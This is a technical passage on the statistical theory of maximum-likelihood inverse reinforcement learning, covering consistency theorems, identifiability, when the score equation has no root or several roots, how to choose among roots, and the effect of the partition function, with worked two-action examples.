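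The proof in *Estimating Equations and Maximum Likelihood asymptotics* (2023), a set of notes from the University of Southern California, instead works with the equation itself and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous maps from a ball to itself. It requires high-probability bounds on the score's second derivatives and a limiting matrix of first derivatives that is definite. The equation need not be the derivative of any likelihood, so the result can also apply when an analyst replaces the score with something easier to compute.

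Positive definite Fisher information is a stronger condition than identifiability. Suppose the reward of action 1 is θ³ instead of θ. Different values of θ still give different behaviour, but the derivative of θ³ is zero at θ* = 0, so the Fisher information is zero and Cramér's conditions fail. The estimate, the cube root of ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)), still converges to 0.

### Differentiating the soft-optimal policy

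To apply any of this to IRL, we need to know when the policy is differentiable in θ. With a finite horizon, a differentiable reward is enough, because the soft recursion builds Q and V from the reward using only smooth operations. Differentiating it gives

∇Qₜ(s, a) = ∇r(s, a; θ) + γ E[∇Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

∇Vₜ(s) = Σₐ πₜ(a | s) ∇Qₜ(s, a)

So ∇Qₜ(s, a) is the discounted total of ∇r that the agent expects to collect after choosing a. For linear rewards ∇r is the feature vector φ, and the gradient of log πₜ is ∇Qₜ − ∇Vₜ. This is the vector Aₜ from the identifiability test. The score equation becomes

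Σᵢ Σₜ Aₜⁱ = 0

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this formula for the score in undiscounted problems with bounded features and general state and action spaces. The covariance matrix of one trajectory's score is then Σₜ E[Aₜ Aₜᵀ], which is the Hessian they use to test identifiability. So for linear rewards, the textbook condition on the Fisher information requires nothing beyond identifiability. With finitely many states, actions and steps, the other conditions on derivatives also hold, because every log-probability is a smooth function of θ.

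Common support also follows from the soft recursion. If every state has k actions, m steps remain and no reward exceeds R in absolute value, then each action has probability at least e^(−2mR)/k. With R = 1, five steps left and four actions, this bound is about 1 in 88,000. Whether a trajectory is possible therefore depends only on the starting and transition distributions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that any event with probability zero under one bounded reward has probability zero under every other.

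Both properties depend on the entropy weight α being positive. In the two-action example, the probability of action 1 is e^(θ/α) / (1 + e^(θ/α)). Its slope at θ = 0 is 1/(4α), which is 0.25 for α = 1 and 25 for α = 0.01. At α = 0 the expert always takes the better action, so the probability jumps from 0 to 1 as θ passes zero.

Suppose such an expert has θ* = 1. Every trajectory shows action 1, which has probability 1 under any positive θ and 0 under any negative θ, so common support fails. The likelihood has no derivative at θ = 0, where the two actions tie and the reward does not determine a policy. The likelihood is constant for all positive θ, so every positive θ is a root of the score equation.

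An infinite horizon causes no new difficulty if γ < 1 and the reward is continuously differentiable. Discounting then makes the linearised recursion solvable, so Q is also differentiable by the implicit function theorem.

### A theorem for finite decision processes

If there are finitely many states, actions and steps, we can prove consistency for several parameters without second or third derivatives or the Fisher information. The log-likelihood is a finite sum, so controlling it on a whole sphere takes little more work than controlling it at two points.

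**Theorem.** Take a process with finitely many states, actions and steps, and with known starting and transition distributions that don't depend on θ. Suppose that:

- the n trajectories are independent draws from the soft-optimal policy at θ*;
- the parameter space contains a ball around θ*;
- r(s, a; θ) is differentiable in θ on that ball;
- no other θ in the ball gives the same distribution of trajectories as θ*.

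Then, with probability 1, the score equation has a root for all large enough n, and we can choose the roots so that they converge to θ*.

**Proof.** Let fₙ(t, s, a) be the share of the n trajectories in which the expert is in state s and takes action a at step t, and let f(t, s, a) be the probability of this under θ*. The average log-likelihood and its limit, leaving out terms that don't depend on θ, are

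Lₙ(θ) = Σ fₙ(t, s, a) log πₜ(a | s; θ)

L(θ) = Σ f(t, s, a) log πₜ(a | s; θ)

where both sums run over steps, states and actions. Choose a radius a small enough that the closed ball B of radius a around θ* lies inside the given one. For every θ in B,

|Lₙ(θ) − L(θ)| ≤ Σ |fₙ(t, s, a) − f(t, s, a)| × M(t, s, a)

where M(t, s, a) is the largest absolute value of log πₜ(a | s; θ) on B. This is finite because log πₜ is continuous and B is closed and bounded. By the strong law, each fₙ converges to f with probability 1. There are finitely many terms and the right-hand side does not involve θ, so Lₙ converges to L uniformly on B.

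Next we compare L(θ*) with L(θ):

L(θ*) − L(θ) = Σₜ Σₛ P(sₜ = s) × KL(πₜ(· | s; θ*), πₜ(· | s; θ))

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the sum is zero only if the two policies agree in every state the expert can reach, and then they produce the same distribution of trajectories. Identifiability rules this out for every θ on the sphere that bounds B. Since L is continuous and the sphere is closed and bounded, L has a largest value on the sphere, and that value is below L(θ*) by some δ > 0.

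Once n is large enough that Lₙ and L differ by less than δ/2 everywhere on B, every θ on the sphere satisfies

Lₙ(θ) < L(θ) + δ/2 ≤ L(θ*) − δ/2 < Lₙ(θ*)

The maximum of Lₙ over B is therefore inside the sphere, and its gradient is zero there. Repeating the argument with radii a/2, a/3 and so on gives roots that get arbitrarily close to θ*. There are countably many radii, so all these statements hold together with probability 1. ∎

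Grouping the data by step, state and action keeps the sum manageable. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to 10³² possible trajectories but only 800 frequencies. The proof still gives no practical sample size, because δ depends on the unknown θ* and may be very small.

The analyst doesn't have to know the transition distribution T in advance. A soft-optimal expert tries every action in every state it reaches, so the recorded transitions are eventually enough to estimate every part of T that affects the likelihood. Since log πₜ is continuous in θ and T together, replacing T with a consistent estimate changes Lₙ by an amount that vanishes uniformly on B, and the rest of the proof still holds.

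Almost the same proof works for min-max IRL with linear rewards. The loss in that method differs from its limit only through the average feature totals, which converge by the strong law of large numbers.

### Dropping the hypotheses one at a time

Without identifiability, δ can be zero. In the loan example, the roots form the line θ₁ = ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)), where θ₂ can take any value. The root on this line with the true value of θ₂ still converges to θ*, but the analyst has no way to find it.

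The proof uses independence across trajectories to apply the law of large numbers. If an expert chooses action 1 with probability 3/4 on the first trajectory and then repeats that choice forever, each trajectory has the right distribution on its own, but p̂ is always 0 or 1 and the score equation never has a root. Steps within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, since the proof only averages across trajectories. For a single long recording, *Extension to Markov Processes of a Result by A. Wald* (Roussas, 1965) extends a consistency proof for the global maximiser from independent data to Markov processes.

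If θ* is on the boundary of the parameter space, the score equation may have no root, even in a very large sample. This can happen in the two-action example if θ is restricted to θ ≥ 0 and the true value is 0. In about half of all samples, p̂ is below 1/2, and the likelihood then decreases as θ increases from 0. Its maximum is at 0, the true value, but the derivative there is negative, so 0 is not a root.

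Differentiability serves a similar purpose by making the maximum a root of the score equation. Suppose half the trajectories come from a situation in which action 1 has reward θ, and half from one in which it has reward |θ|. Action 2 has reward 0 in both, and θ* = 0. The parameter is identifiable because its sign can be determined from the first situation. Now suppose action 1's share of choices in the second situation is below 1/2, and is further from 1/2 than its share in the first. The likelihood then rises up to θ = 0 and falls after it, with a corner at the maximum and no root anywhere. This happens in about a quarter of samples, however large n is. Rewards built from ReLU units also have corners, but these affect the result only if θ* lies on one, since the theorem uses derivatives only near θ*.

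When the support depends on θ, a maximum can again fail to be a root. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences gives the example of data drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The log-likelihood is −n log θ for any θ at or above the largest observation, and −∞ below it. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the largest observation, which converges to θ*, but the derivative −n/θ is never zero.

In the last three examples, the likelihood still has a consistent maximiser, but solving the score equation can fail to find it. This suggests studying the maximiser directly.

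### Wald's theorem on the global maximum

Abraham Wald proved a consistency theorem for global maximisers of the likelihood in 1949, and Wellner (2001) proves a version for independent data in *Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*. Wellner's version requires an identifiable parameter, a compact parameter space (closed and bounded, for a vector of numbers) and a technical measurability condition. The density must be upper semicontinuous in θ, so it may jump upwards at a point but not downwards. The log-likelihood ratio log p(τ; θ) − log p(τ; θ*) must stay below some function of τ that has a finite mean and doesn't depend on θ. Under these conditions, every sequence of global maximisers converges to the true parameter θ* with probability 1.

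Wald's method also solves the problem of the ridge between the points. It first removes a small open ball around θ* from the parameter space. At each remaining θ, the expected log-likelihood ratio is negative. For a small enough patch around θ, the expected value of the *largest* ratio within the patch is negative too. By compactness, finitely many patches cover everything outside the ball. The law of large numbers applies to each patch, so eventually every θ outside the ball has a lower likelihood than θ*. A global maximiser has a likelihood at least as high as that of θ*, so it must be inside the ball.

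For a finite decision process with a soft-optimal expert, the bound on the ratio holds automatically. The product of action probabilities under θ is at most 1, and under θ* it is positive for every trajectory the expert can produce. A continuous reward gives a continuous density. So if the parameter space is compact and θ is identifiable, maximum-likelihood IRL is strongly consistent, even if θ* is on the boundary or the reward has corners where it is not differentiable.

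Compactness can fail in a way that matters. Suppose the analyst knows the length of a vector of two feature weights and describes its direction by an angle θ, from 0 up to but not including 2π. If the true angle is 0, the estimated direction will fall slightly to one side in about half of all samples and slightly to the other side in the rest. On one side θ̂ is just above 0, and on the other it is just below 6.28. More data will not settle it. Adding 2π to the space would make it compact, but 0 and 2π describe the same reward, so identifiability would fail. (The reward function itself converges, so here the fault is in the choice of parameter.)

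Other conditions can replace compactness. The Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences gives a theorem by C. R. Rao for multinomial data, where each observation falls into one of finitely many cells. Trajectories of a finite process are multinomial, with one cell per trajectory. Rao assumes that the map from θ to the cell probabilities has a continuous inverse, so that parameters far apart can't give nearly the same behaviour. The maximum-likelihood estimate, if it exists, is then consistent. The angle example violates the assumption, because angles near 0 and near 2π give nearly the same behaviour.

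Concavity can also rule out a better optimum far from θ*. If a concave function is lower everywhere on a sphere than at its centre, it is also lower everywhere outside the sphere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the min-max loss is convex, and that maximum-likelihood IRL is equivalent to it when transitions are deterministic. For linear, identifiable rewards, the root near θ* is therefore the global optimum in both cases, even if the weights can be any real numbers.

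| | Cramér, several parameters | Finite-process theorem | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter space | θ* in the interior | θ* in the interior | compact |
| Smoothness in θ | three derivatives, with a bound on the third | one derivative | upper semicontinuous |
| Fisher information | positive definite | no condition | no condition |
| What converges | some sequence of roots | some sequence of roots | every sequence of global maximisers |
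| Type of convergence | in probability | with probability 1 | with probability 1 |

Wald's conclusion implies that a consistent root exists whenever θ* is an interior point and the likelihood is differentiable. As Kraft and LeCam point out, a consistent maximiser eventually lies in the interior, so the derivative of the likelihood is zero at that point. However, a consistent root can exist even when the maximiser is inconsistent. Kraft and LeCam construct examples that satisfy the usual regularity conditions but have inconsistent maximum-likelihood estimates. In one of them, according to the Encyclopedia, a unique maximum exists and solves the likelihood equation. The equation also has a consistent root in that example, but it isn't the maximum.

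### Which root?

Cramér's theorem and the finite-process theorem establish that a consistent root exists but don't identify it. The proof in *Large Sample and Asymptotic Results* uses the root closest to θ*, which an analyst can't find without already knowing θ*. The Encyclopedia suggests taking the root closest to another estimate known to be consistent. If the equation has only one root, there is no choice to make. Lehmann (1980), in *Efficient Likelihood Estimators*, argues that likelihood estimation should concentrate on finding a consistent sequence of roots rather than on maximising the likelihood.

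A vanishing gradient is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has recovered the reward. With the reward θ³ for action 1, the derivative of the average log-likelihood is

3θ² [p̂ − e^(θ³) / (1 + e^(θ³))]

The root that makes the bracket zero converges to θ*, but θ = 0 is also a root, whatever the data are. If θ* = 1, an optimiser that starts at 0 will stay there, even with a million trajectories.

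## When is there no root, or more than one?

The root theorem guarantees a root near θ* only with probability tending to 1, so in a finite sample the analyst may find no root. The analyst may also find several, and the theorem gives no way to tell which one is near θ*.

### When every choice agrees

In the two-action example with θ* = ln 3, all n choices are the same with probability 0.75ⁿ + 0.25ⁿ. This is about 5.6% for n = 10 and less than one in a million for n = 50. If every choice is action 1, the derivative of the average log-likelihood is 1/(1 + e^θ), which is positive everywhere, so the likelihood keeps rising with θ and the estimate is infinite.

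Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, discusses the same case. The observed share p̂ = 1 is still a valid estimate of the choice probability, but the usual standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the expert never takes action 2. Geyer suggests instead a one-sided interval containing every θ that gives the observed sample a probability of at least 5%. After ten identical choices, action 1 must have a probability of at least 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741, so the interval is θ ≥ 1.05, which narrowly includes the true value of 1.099.

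Software often fails to report the problem. A gradient method that stops once the derivative falls below 0.0001 will stop near θ = 9.2, a value determined only by the tolerance. Geyer describes a regression with 64 parameters in which a standard R function gave no warning, even though the maximum was at infinity.

Large samples can have the same problem if some actions are rare. Suppose hard braking has its own feature and the expert brakes hard in one drive out of 1,000. Then a sample of 1,000 drives has a 37% chance of containing no hard braking, in which case the estimated weight on that feature is minus infinity.

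### The boundary condition

For linear rewards, whether a finite root exists depends on the average feature totals φ̄ in the demonstrations. Let C be the set of expected feature totals that policies can achieve. C is convex, because an agent can choose between two policies at random before starting. In the two-action example, the only feature is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so C is the interval from 0 to 1, and a finite root exists when φ̄ is strictly between 0 and 1.

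The general condition is that φ̄ lies in the relative interior of C, meaning inside C and not on its edge. ("Relative" covers flat sets, such as a disc in three-dimensional space, which have no ordinary interior. If θ is identifiable, C isn't flat.) *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) restates the theorem in the form used here and credits it to Barndorff-Nielsen. He proved it for exponential families, which are models whose log-probability is linear in θ apart from a normalising term. The theorem applies directly to trajectories when γ = 1, the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic.

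For min-max IRL in a finite process with identifiable θ, we can also prove the condition for random transitions. A root is a θ whose soft-optimal policy has expected features φ̄. Soft-optimal policies give every action positive probability, so their expected features are never on the edge of C. If a root exists, φ̄ must therefore be inside C. Conversely, suppose φ̄ is inside C, and let θ = sξ for any nonzero direction ξ and s > 0. The loss is J(θ) − θ·φ̄. Entropy is never negative, so J(sξ) is at least s times the maximum of ξ·μ over μ in C. This maximum exceeds ξ·φ̄, so the loss goes to infinity as s grows. Since the loss is convex and goes to infinity in every direction, it has a minimum, where the gradient is zero and θ is a root.

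If the expert is soft-optimal, φ̄ converges to the expected features at θ*, which are inside C. So with probability tending to 1, φ̄ is also inside C and a finite root exists.

An expert who always takes the best action has expected features that maximise θ*·μ over C, so they lie on the edge of C unless every policy earns the same reward. If the starting state and transitions are also deterministic, φ̄ equals this edge point in every sample, so there is never a finite root. If the transitions are random, φ̄ may fall inside C by chance, but the root then goes to infinity as n grows.

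Geyer proves that a maximum exists exactly when the likelihood is constant along every direction of recession, meaning every direction in which the likelihood never falls, however far θ moves. In the exponential-family case, δ is a direction of recession when no point of C has a larger inner product with δ than φ̄ does, which means that the recorded behaviour is optimal for the reward with weights δ. So a finite estimate exists exactly when the recorded behaviour is optimal only for those rewards in the family that give every policy the same value.

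Suppose a driver can take the left lane, with features (1, 0), take the right lane, with features (0, 1), or stop, with features (0, 0). In ten drives, the driver takes the left lane six times and the right lane four times, so φ̄ = (0.6, 0.4), which is on an edge of the triangle C. Adding the same amount to both weights always raises the likelihood, because it makes stopping less likely. But the difference between the weights has a finite estimate, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) treats such cases by adding limiting distributions to the model, here one in which the driver never stops. A maximum then always exists, though it may not correspond to any finite θ.

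If a driver with weights (2, 1) always takes the better lane, every drive goes left, and φ̄ is the corner (1, 0). This behaviour is optimal whenever θ₁ is at least as large as both θ₂ and 0, so we can't tell from the data whether the weights point in the direction (2, 1) or (1, −5).

The estimate can be finite even when some actions are never observed. For example, three actions might have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. If the expert always takes the middle action, then φ̄ = 1 is inside C and θ̂ = 0.

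When transitions are random, maximum-likelihood IRL can have a finite estimate even though min-max IRL has none. Suppose the expert chooses between a safe action worth nothing and a gamble that pays θ with probability 1/2. The feature counts wins, so C runs from 0 to 0.5. In four trajectories, the expert gambles three times and wins every time. Then φ̄ = 0.75, which is higher than any policy can achieve on average, so the min-max loss keeps falling as θ grows and has no minimum. The maximum-likelihood estimate depends on how often the expert gambles, not on how often the gambles win. The expert gambles with probability e^(θ/2) / (1 + e^(θ/2)), and setting this to the observed 3/4 gives θ̂ = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20.

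More generally, in a finite process with identifiable linear rewards, the maximum-likelihood estimate exists once the data contain every action in every state the expert can reach at each step. If θ goes to infinity, the reward moves arbitrarily far from every shaping term, and some action's probability goes to zero. The data contain that action, so the log-likelihood goes to minus infinity. The log-likelihood therefore has a maximum at a finite θ.

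### Bounds and penalties

Restricting θ to a closed and bounded set guarantees that a continuous likelihood has a maximum. In the two-action example with θ between −10 and 10, if every choice in the sample is action 1, then θ̂ = 10. The derivative is still positive there, so θ̂ isn't a root, but the estimator is consistent by Wald's theorem. However, the set must contain θ*. With bounds of −1 and 1, the estimate would converge to 1, although the true value is 1.099. Newey and McFadden remark in their handbook chapter *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* that the theory requires known bounds but that analysts often ignore this requirement.

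*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) requires the feature weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. This bounds the parameter set and fixes the scale of the reward. Behaviour depends on the ratio of the reward to the expert's temperature, which sets how random the choices are, so the constraint is harmless only if the analyst knows or estimates the temperature. If the analyst estimates it, the problem of infinite estimates can return in another form, because perfectly consistent choices push the estimated temperature to zero.

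A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)|θ|² from the average log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of a finite process is never positive, and the penalty grows without limit, so a maximum always exists. In the two-action example, the penalised score equation is

p̂ − e^θ / (1 + e^θ) = λθ

| Penalty λ | Estimate if p̂ = 0.75 | Estimate if p̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 3.36 |
| 0.001 | 1.09 | 5.25 |
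| 0 | 1.10 | none |

With the penalty λ fixed at 0.1, the estimate converges to 0.74 instead of 1.10, so it is inconsistent. It becomes consistent if λ shrinks to zero as n grows. Newey and McFadden prove that if a concave objective converges at each θ to a limit with a single maximum at an interior point θ*, then the maximiser exists with probability tending to 1 and converges to θ*. Their result does not require θ to be bounded. When the log-likelihood is concave, the penalised version is too, and it has the same limit if λ goes to zero. Setting λ = 1/n gives the most probable θ given the data, under a normal prior with variance 1 for each weight.

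The last column shows a deterministic expert. Every sample has p̂ = 1, so a shrinking penalty makes each estimate finite, but the estimates grow without limit. A penalty can also hide a failure of identifiability. In the loan example, the penalized estimate of θ₂ is always 0, because the likelihood doesn't depend on θ₂ and the penalty is smallest at 0.

### Several roots

Now suppose the reward of action 1 is θ² and that of action 2 is still 0. The derivative of the average log-likelihood is

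2θ [p̂ − e^(θ²) / (1 + e^(θ²))]

One root is θ = 0, whatever the data are. If p̂ is above 1/2 and below 1, there are two more, at θ = ±√ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)). For p̂ = 0.75 these are ±1.048. These two fit equally well because θ and −θ give the same reward function. Requiring θ ≥ 0 removes this ambiguity, but 0 is still a root, even though increasing θ slightly from 0 improves the fit.

The root theorem still applies when θ* = 1.048, because the likelihood is differentiable and no other θ in a small interval around θ* gives the same behaviour. A good root therefore exists with probability tending to 1, but an algorithm may not find it. Gradient ascent from θ = 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. At θ = 0.01 the gradient is 0.005, so a program that starts there with a gradient tolerance of 0.01 stops immediately. Newton's method searches for any point where the gradient is zero,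 whether it is a maximum or a minimum. Starting from 0.3 with p̂ = 0.75, it jumps to −0.07 and then converges to 0.

Bad roots can also be local maxima of the likelihood, even if θ is identifiable at the true value. Let action 1 have reward θ³ − 3θ and let θ* = 2.104, so the true reward is 3 and the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.953. No other θ gives this reward. But the reward also has a local maximum of 2 at θ = −1, where the model gives action 1 a probability of 0.881. With enough data, gradient ascent with small steps converges to −1 from any starting point below 1 and to the root near θ* from any starting point above 1, and adding more trajectories doesn't remove the root at −1.

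Small, Wang and Yang (2000), in *Eliminating multiple root problems in estimation*, point out that theory often guarantees a unique consistent root but leaves considerable doubt about which root it is. They review several ways to choose, including bootstrapping, testing each root for consistency, and iterating from an estimate known to be consistent.

### Choosing a root

If the log-likelihood is concave, every root is a global maximum, and there is at most one root when the rewards are identifiable. With linear rewards, the log-likelihood can be non-concave only when transitions are random, and the min-max loss is convex even then.

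The choice of parameter can affect whether a search finds the maximum. Newey and McFadden extend their theorem to objectives that become concave after a one-to-one change of parameter with a continuous inverse. The earlier example with reward θ³ fits this condition because the likelihood is concave in η = θ³. An analyst who searches over θ may get stuck at 0, but can avoid this by maximizing over η and taking the cube root of the result. In the θ² example, the same approach would need the restriction θ ≥ 0 because squaring is not one-to-one.

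Without concavity, the obvious remedy is to look for the global maximum. Newey and McFadden recommend running the algorithm from several starting values and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. In the cubic example, the average log-likelihood is about −0.191 at the good root and −0.222 at the bad one. With 100 trajectories, the total difference is about 3.1, so the likelihood is about 22 times higher at the good root. This only helps if at least one run starts above 1, and with many parameters there may be no practical way to cover all the possible starting values.

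The maximisation need not be exact. Newey and McFadden note that their basic theorem on a closed and bounded set still holds if the average log-likelihood at θ̂ falls short of its maximum by an amount that goes to zero. Under the theorem's other conditions, a small gap in the likelihood is therefore enough for consistency, but a small gradient is not.

A third remedy starts from an estimate θ̃ that is already consistent and takes one Newton step:

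θ̂ = θ̃ + Î⁻¹ × (average score at θ̃)

where Î is an estimate of the Fisher information. The starting error must shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. Under the usual smoothness conditions, Newey and McFadden show that θ̂ then has the same large-sample variance as the maximum-likelihood estimate. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) proves a similar result and describes the step as selecting the efficient root near θ*. The analyst doesn't need to find the other roots or compare their likelihoods.

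Suppose the first 100 of 1,000 trajectories in the original two-action example have a share of 0.70, and all 1,000 have a share of 0.76. The first 100 give θ̃ = 0.847. One step with the full data gives

0.847 + (0.76 − 0.70) / (0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 1.133

The exact root is 1.153, and a second step reaches it to three decimals.

For linear rewards in a finite process, the observed choice proportions can supply a starting estimate. The identity behind the identifiability test can be written as

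θ·φ(s, a) − v(s) + γ E[v(s′)] = log π(a | s)

The analyst can replace π with the observed proportions and solve for θ and v by least squares. The equations are linear, so multiple local maxima don't arise. If θ passes the rank test and the expert keeps visiting every state, the estimate of θ converges to θ*, with an error of order 1/√n. This method is usable only once every action has appeared in every state, since log 0 is undefined.

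A rough starting guess isn't enough, as the example of Newton's method started at 0.3 showed. *Optimal stable Ornstein-Uhlenbeck regression* (2020) uses a one-step estimator to avoid a difficult numerical maximisation, and notes that a starting estimate that converges much more slowly may need a refined version of the step.

### What reaching a stationary point adds

A guarantee that an algorithm approaches a stationary point, like the one Zeng and colleagues prove, rules out cycling forever or stopping where the gradient is still large. For nonlinear rewards, it doesn't rule out ending at θ = −1 in the cubic example.

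Being an approximate stationary point is an even weaker condition, because there may be no root nearby. In the two-action example, the score equation has no root when all the choices are the same, but θ = 9.2 still satisfies it to within about 0.0001.

In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee of global optimality for neural-network rewards. They use a two-layer ReLU network, fix its output weights at random values and train only the first layer. A very wide network of this kind is almost linear in its weights near their starting values, which makes the optimisation easier to analyse. They report that their algorithm finds an ε-approximate globally optimal reward estimate in on the order of 1/ε⁸ steps.

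This addresses the problem of bad local maxima, at least for networks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also say that the algorithm identifies the expert's true reward, but global optimality doesn't imply that. If the network can represent shaping terms, many rewards attain the same maximum likelihood, and the algorithm may return any of them.

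## What does the partition function do in the score equation?

The theorems about roots apply to the exact score equation, which contains the partition function Z. Analysts often approximate Z or use the partition function of a slightly different model of the expert. Either choice can shift the root, and collecting more data won't correct the shift.

### Observed average equals model average

Z has its simplest form when the starting state is fixed, transitions are deterministic and γ = 1. Let R(τ; θ) be the total reward of a trajectory. The soft-optimal policy then gives each possible trajectory the probability

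p(τ; θ) = exp(R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(R(τ; θ))

where the sum runs over all trajectories that the environment allows. The average log-likelihood is the average total reward of the demonstrations minus log Z. Differentiating log Z gives

∇ log Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ exp(R(τ; θ)) ∇R(τ; θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) ∇R(τ; θ)

The last expression is the expected value of ∇R when trajectories come from the model itself. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero therefore gives

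(1/n) Σᵢ ∇R(τᵢ; θ) = E_θ[∇R(τ; θ)]

For linear rewards, ∇R is the vector of feature totals, so the score equation sets the observed feature averages equal to the model's. In the two-action example, Z = 1 + e^θ, the observed average is p̂, and the model average is e^θ / (1 + e^θ). Zeng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected log-likelihood has the same form in a discounted process with random transitions and no last step, even if the reward is nonlinear.

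For linear rewards, the Hessian of log Z is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the model. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so log Z is convex and the log-likelihood is concave.

### Leaving Z out

Raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories increases both the first part of the log-likelihood and log Z. The likelihood improves only if their reward rises more than the average reward of the model's trajectories.

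Without log Z, the objective in the two-action example is p̂θ, which increases without bound in θ whenever action 1 appears in the data. A search over θ between −10 and 10 then returns 10, even if the expert chose action 1 in only one of 100 trajectories. Freezing Z at its starting value has the same effect, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

An algorithm makes the same mistake if it computes the model average once and reuses it. If it starts at θ = 0, where the model average is 0.5, and p̂ = 0.75, the gradient stays at 0.25 and θ grows without limit. If it updates the model average as θ changes, the gradient reaches zero at θ = ln 3. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm uses one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the current policy at each step. The policy trajectory gives a noisy estimate of ∇ log Z. The policy has to adapt faster than θ so that it stays close to the soft-optimal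 policy for the current reward.

With some nonlinear rewards, leaving out Z gives a finite answer, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose action 1 has reward −(θ − 2)², action 2 has reward 0, and the analyst knows that θ is at most 2. If θ* = 1, the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.27. Without log Z, the objective is −p̂(θ − 2)², so the estimate is θ = 2 for every sample with positive p̂. At θ = 2, the model gives action 1 a probability of 0.5.

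### One normaliser for each state

In general, the soft-optimal policy doesn't have a single Z. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, write it as a ratio, with one normaliser for each state:

πₜ(a | s) = Zₜ(s, a) / Zₜ(s)

These are the exponentials of Qₜ(s, a) and Vₜ(s), so the value function is the log of a partition function for the rest of the trajectory.

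With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, the separate normalisers combine into one. The log-probability of each action is then

log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)

When we add these up along a trajectory, every V cancels except the first, leaving R(τ; θ) − V₀(s₀). The trajectory-level Z is therefore exp V₀(s₀), as Gleave and Toyer also show. If the starting state varies, each starting state has its own Z. With γ < 1, the values no longer cancel, so the formula with a single Z isn't exact even without randomness.

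We can check this with the earlier example of an expert who either stops for a reward of 1, or moves on for nothing and then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0. There are three trajectories, with total rewards 1, 1 and 0, so Z = 2e + 1 ≈ 6.44. Moving on and then taking the better action has probability e/6.44 ≈ 0.42. The step-by-step policy gives 0.58 × 0.73, which is also 0.42.

Normalising at each state works here because V increases with the number of options that remain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of what happens without this property. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that chooses each action according to its ordinary optimal value splits the first choice evenly, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In the soft-optimal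 model, the two options at the later fork raise V there by log 2, so the shared road is twice as likely as the separate one and each route gets one third.

Z may also be infinite if the task has no fixed last step. Suppose a state has one action that ends the task with zero reward and two that return to the same state with a reward of −c. There are 2ᵏ trajectories with k loops, each with weight e^(−ck), so Z is the sum of (2e^(−c))ᵏ over all k. This is finite only if c is above ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With c = 0.5, Z is infinite even though every loop has a negative reward, because the number of trajectories grows faster than their weights shrink. Ziebart and colleagues note this possibility in their 2008 paper, and argue that the best-fitting reward weights always give a finite Z if the demonstrations all end.

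### One Z when outcomes are random

The main application in the 2008 paper was to taxi routes in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the model was deterministic, so a single Z was appropriate. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues imagined fixing the outcome of every action in advance. This makes the process deterministic, and one can then average over the possible outcomes. Because that average is usually intractable, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set of outcomes. The result is

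p(τ; θ) = I(s₀) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ)

In this trajectory-level model, the reward factor changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as actions, so a lucky trajectory becomes more likely because its reward is high. Gleave and Toyer describe this as an agent that can get the outcome it wants at a "log cost". For an outcome with probability 1/2, that cost is log 2 ≈ 0.69, however bad the alternative is.

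*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains the same effect through the recursion for Q. In the soft-optimal model, Q contains the expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)]. In the trajectory-level model, it contains log E[exp V(s′)], which a single very good outcome can dominate. By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp V(s′)] is always at least as large as E[V(s′)], and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artefact of exact inference in the model. If V(s′) is equally likely to be 1 or −100, its expected value is −49.5, but the trajectory-level value is 0.31. An agent using the trajectory-level Q would therefore prefer this gamble to a certain reward of 0.3.

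### A gamble with the wrong limit

Suppose the expert chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble with reward 2θ or 0, each equally likely. The gamble's expected reward is θ, so the soft-optimal expert gambles with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). With θ* = ln 3, this probability is 0.75.

The only feature equals 2 for a win and 0 otherwise. The expert wins in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of trajectories, so the observed average feature converges to 0.75.

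Now the analyst fits the trajectory-level model. The safe trajectory has weight 1, winning has weight ½e^(2θ) and losing has weight ½, so

Z(θ) = (3 + e^(2θ)) / 2

The derivative of log Z is the model's average feature. Setting it equal to the limit of the observed average gives

2e^(2θ) / (3 + e^(2θ)) = 0.75

The solution is e^(2θ) = 1.8, or θ ≈ 0.294. As the analyst collects more trajectories, the estimate converges to this value instead of 1.099.

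| | Safe | Gamble and win | Gamble and lose |
|---|---|---|---|
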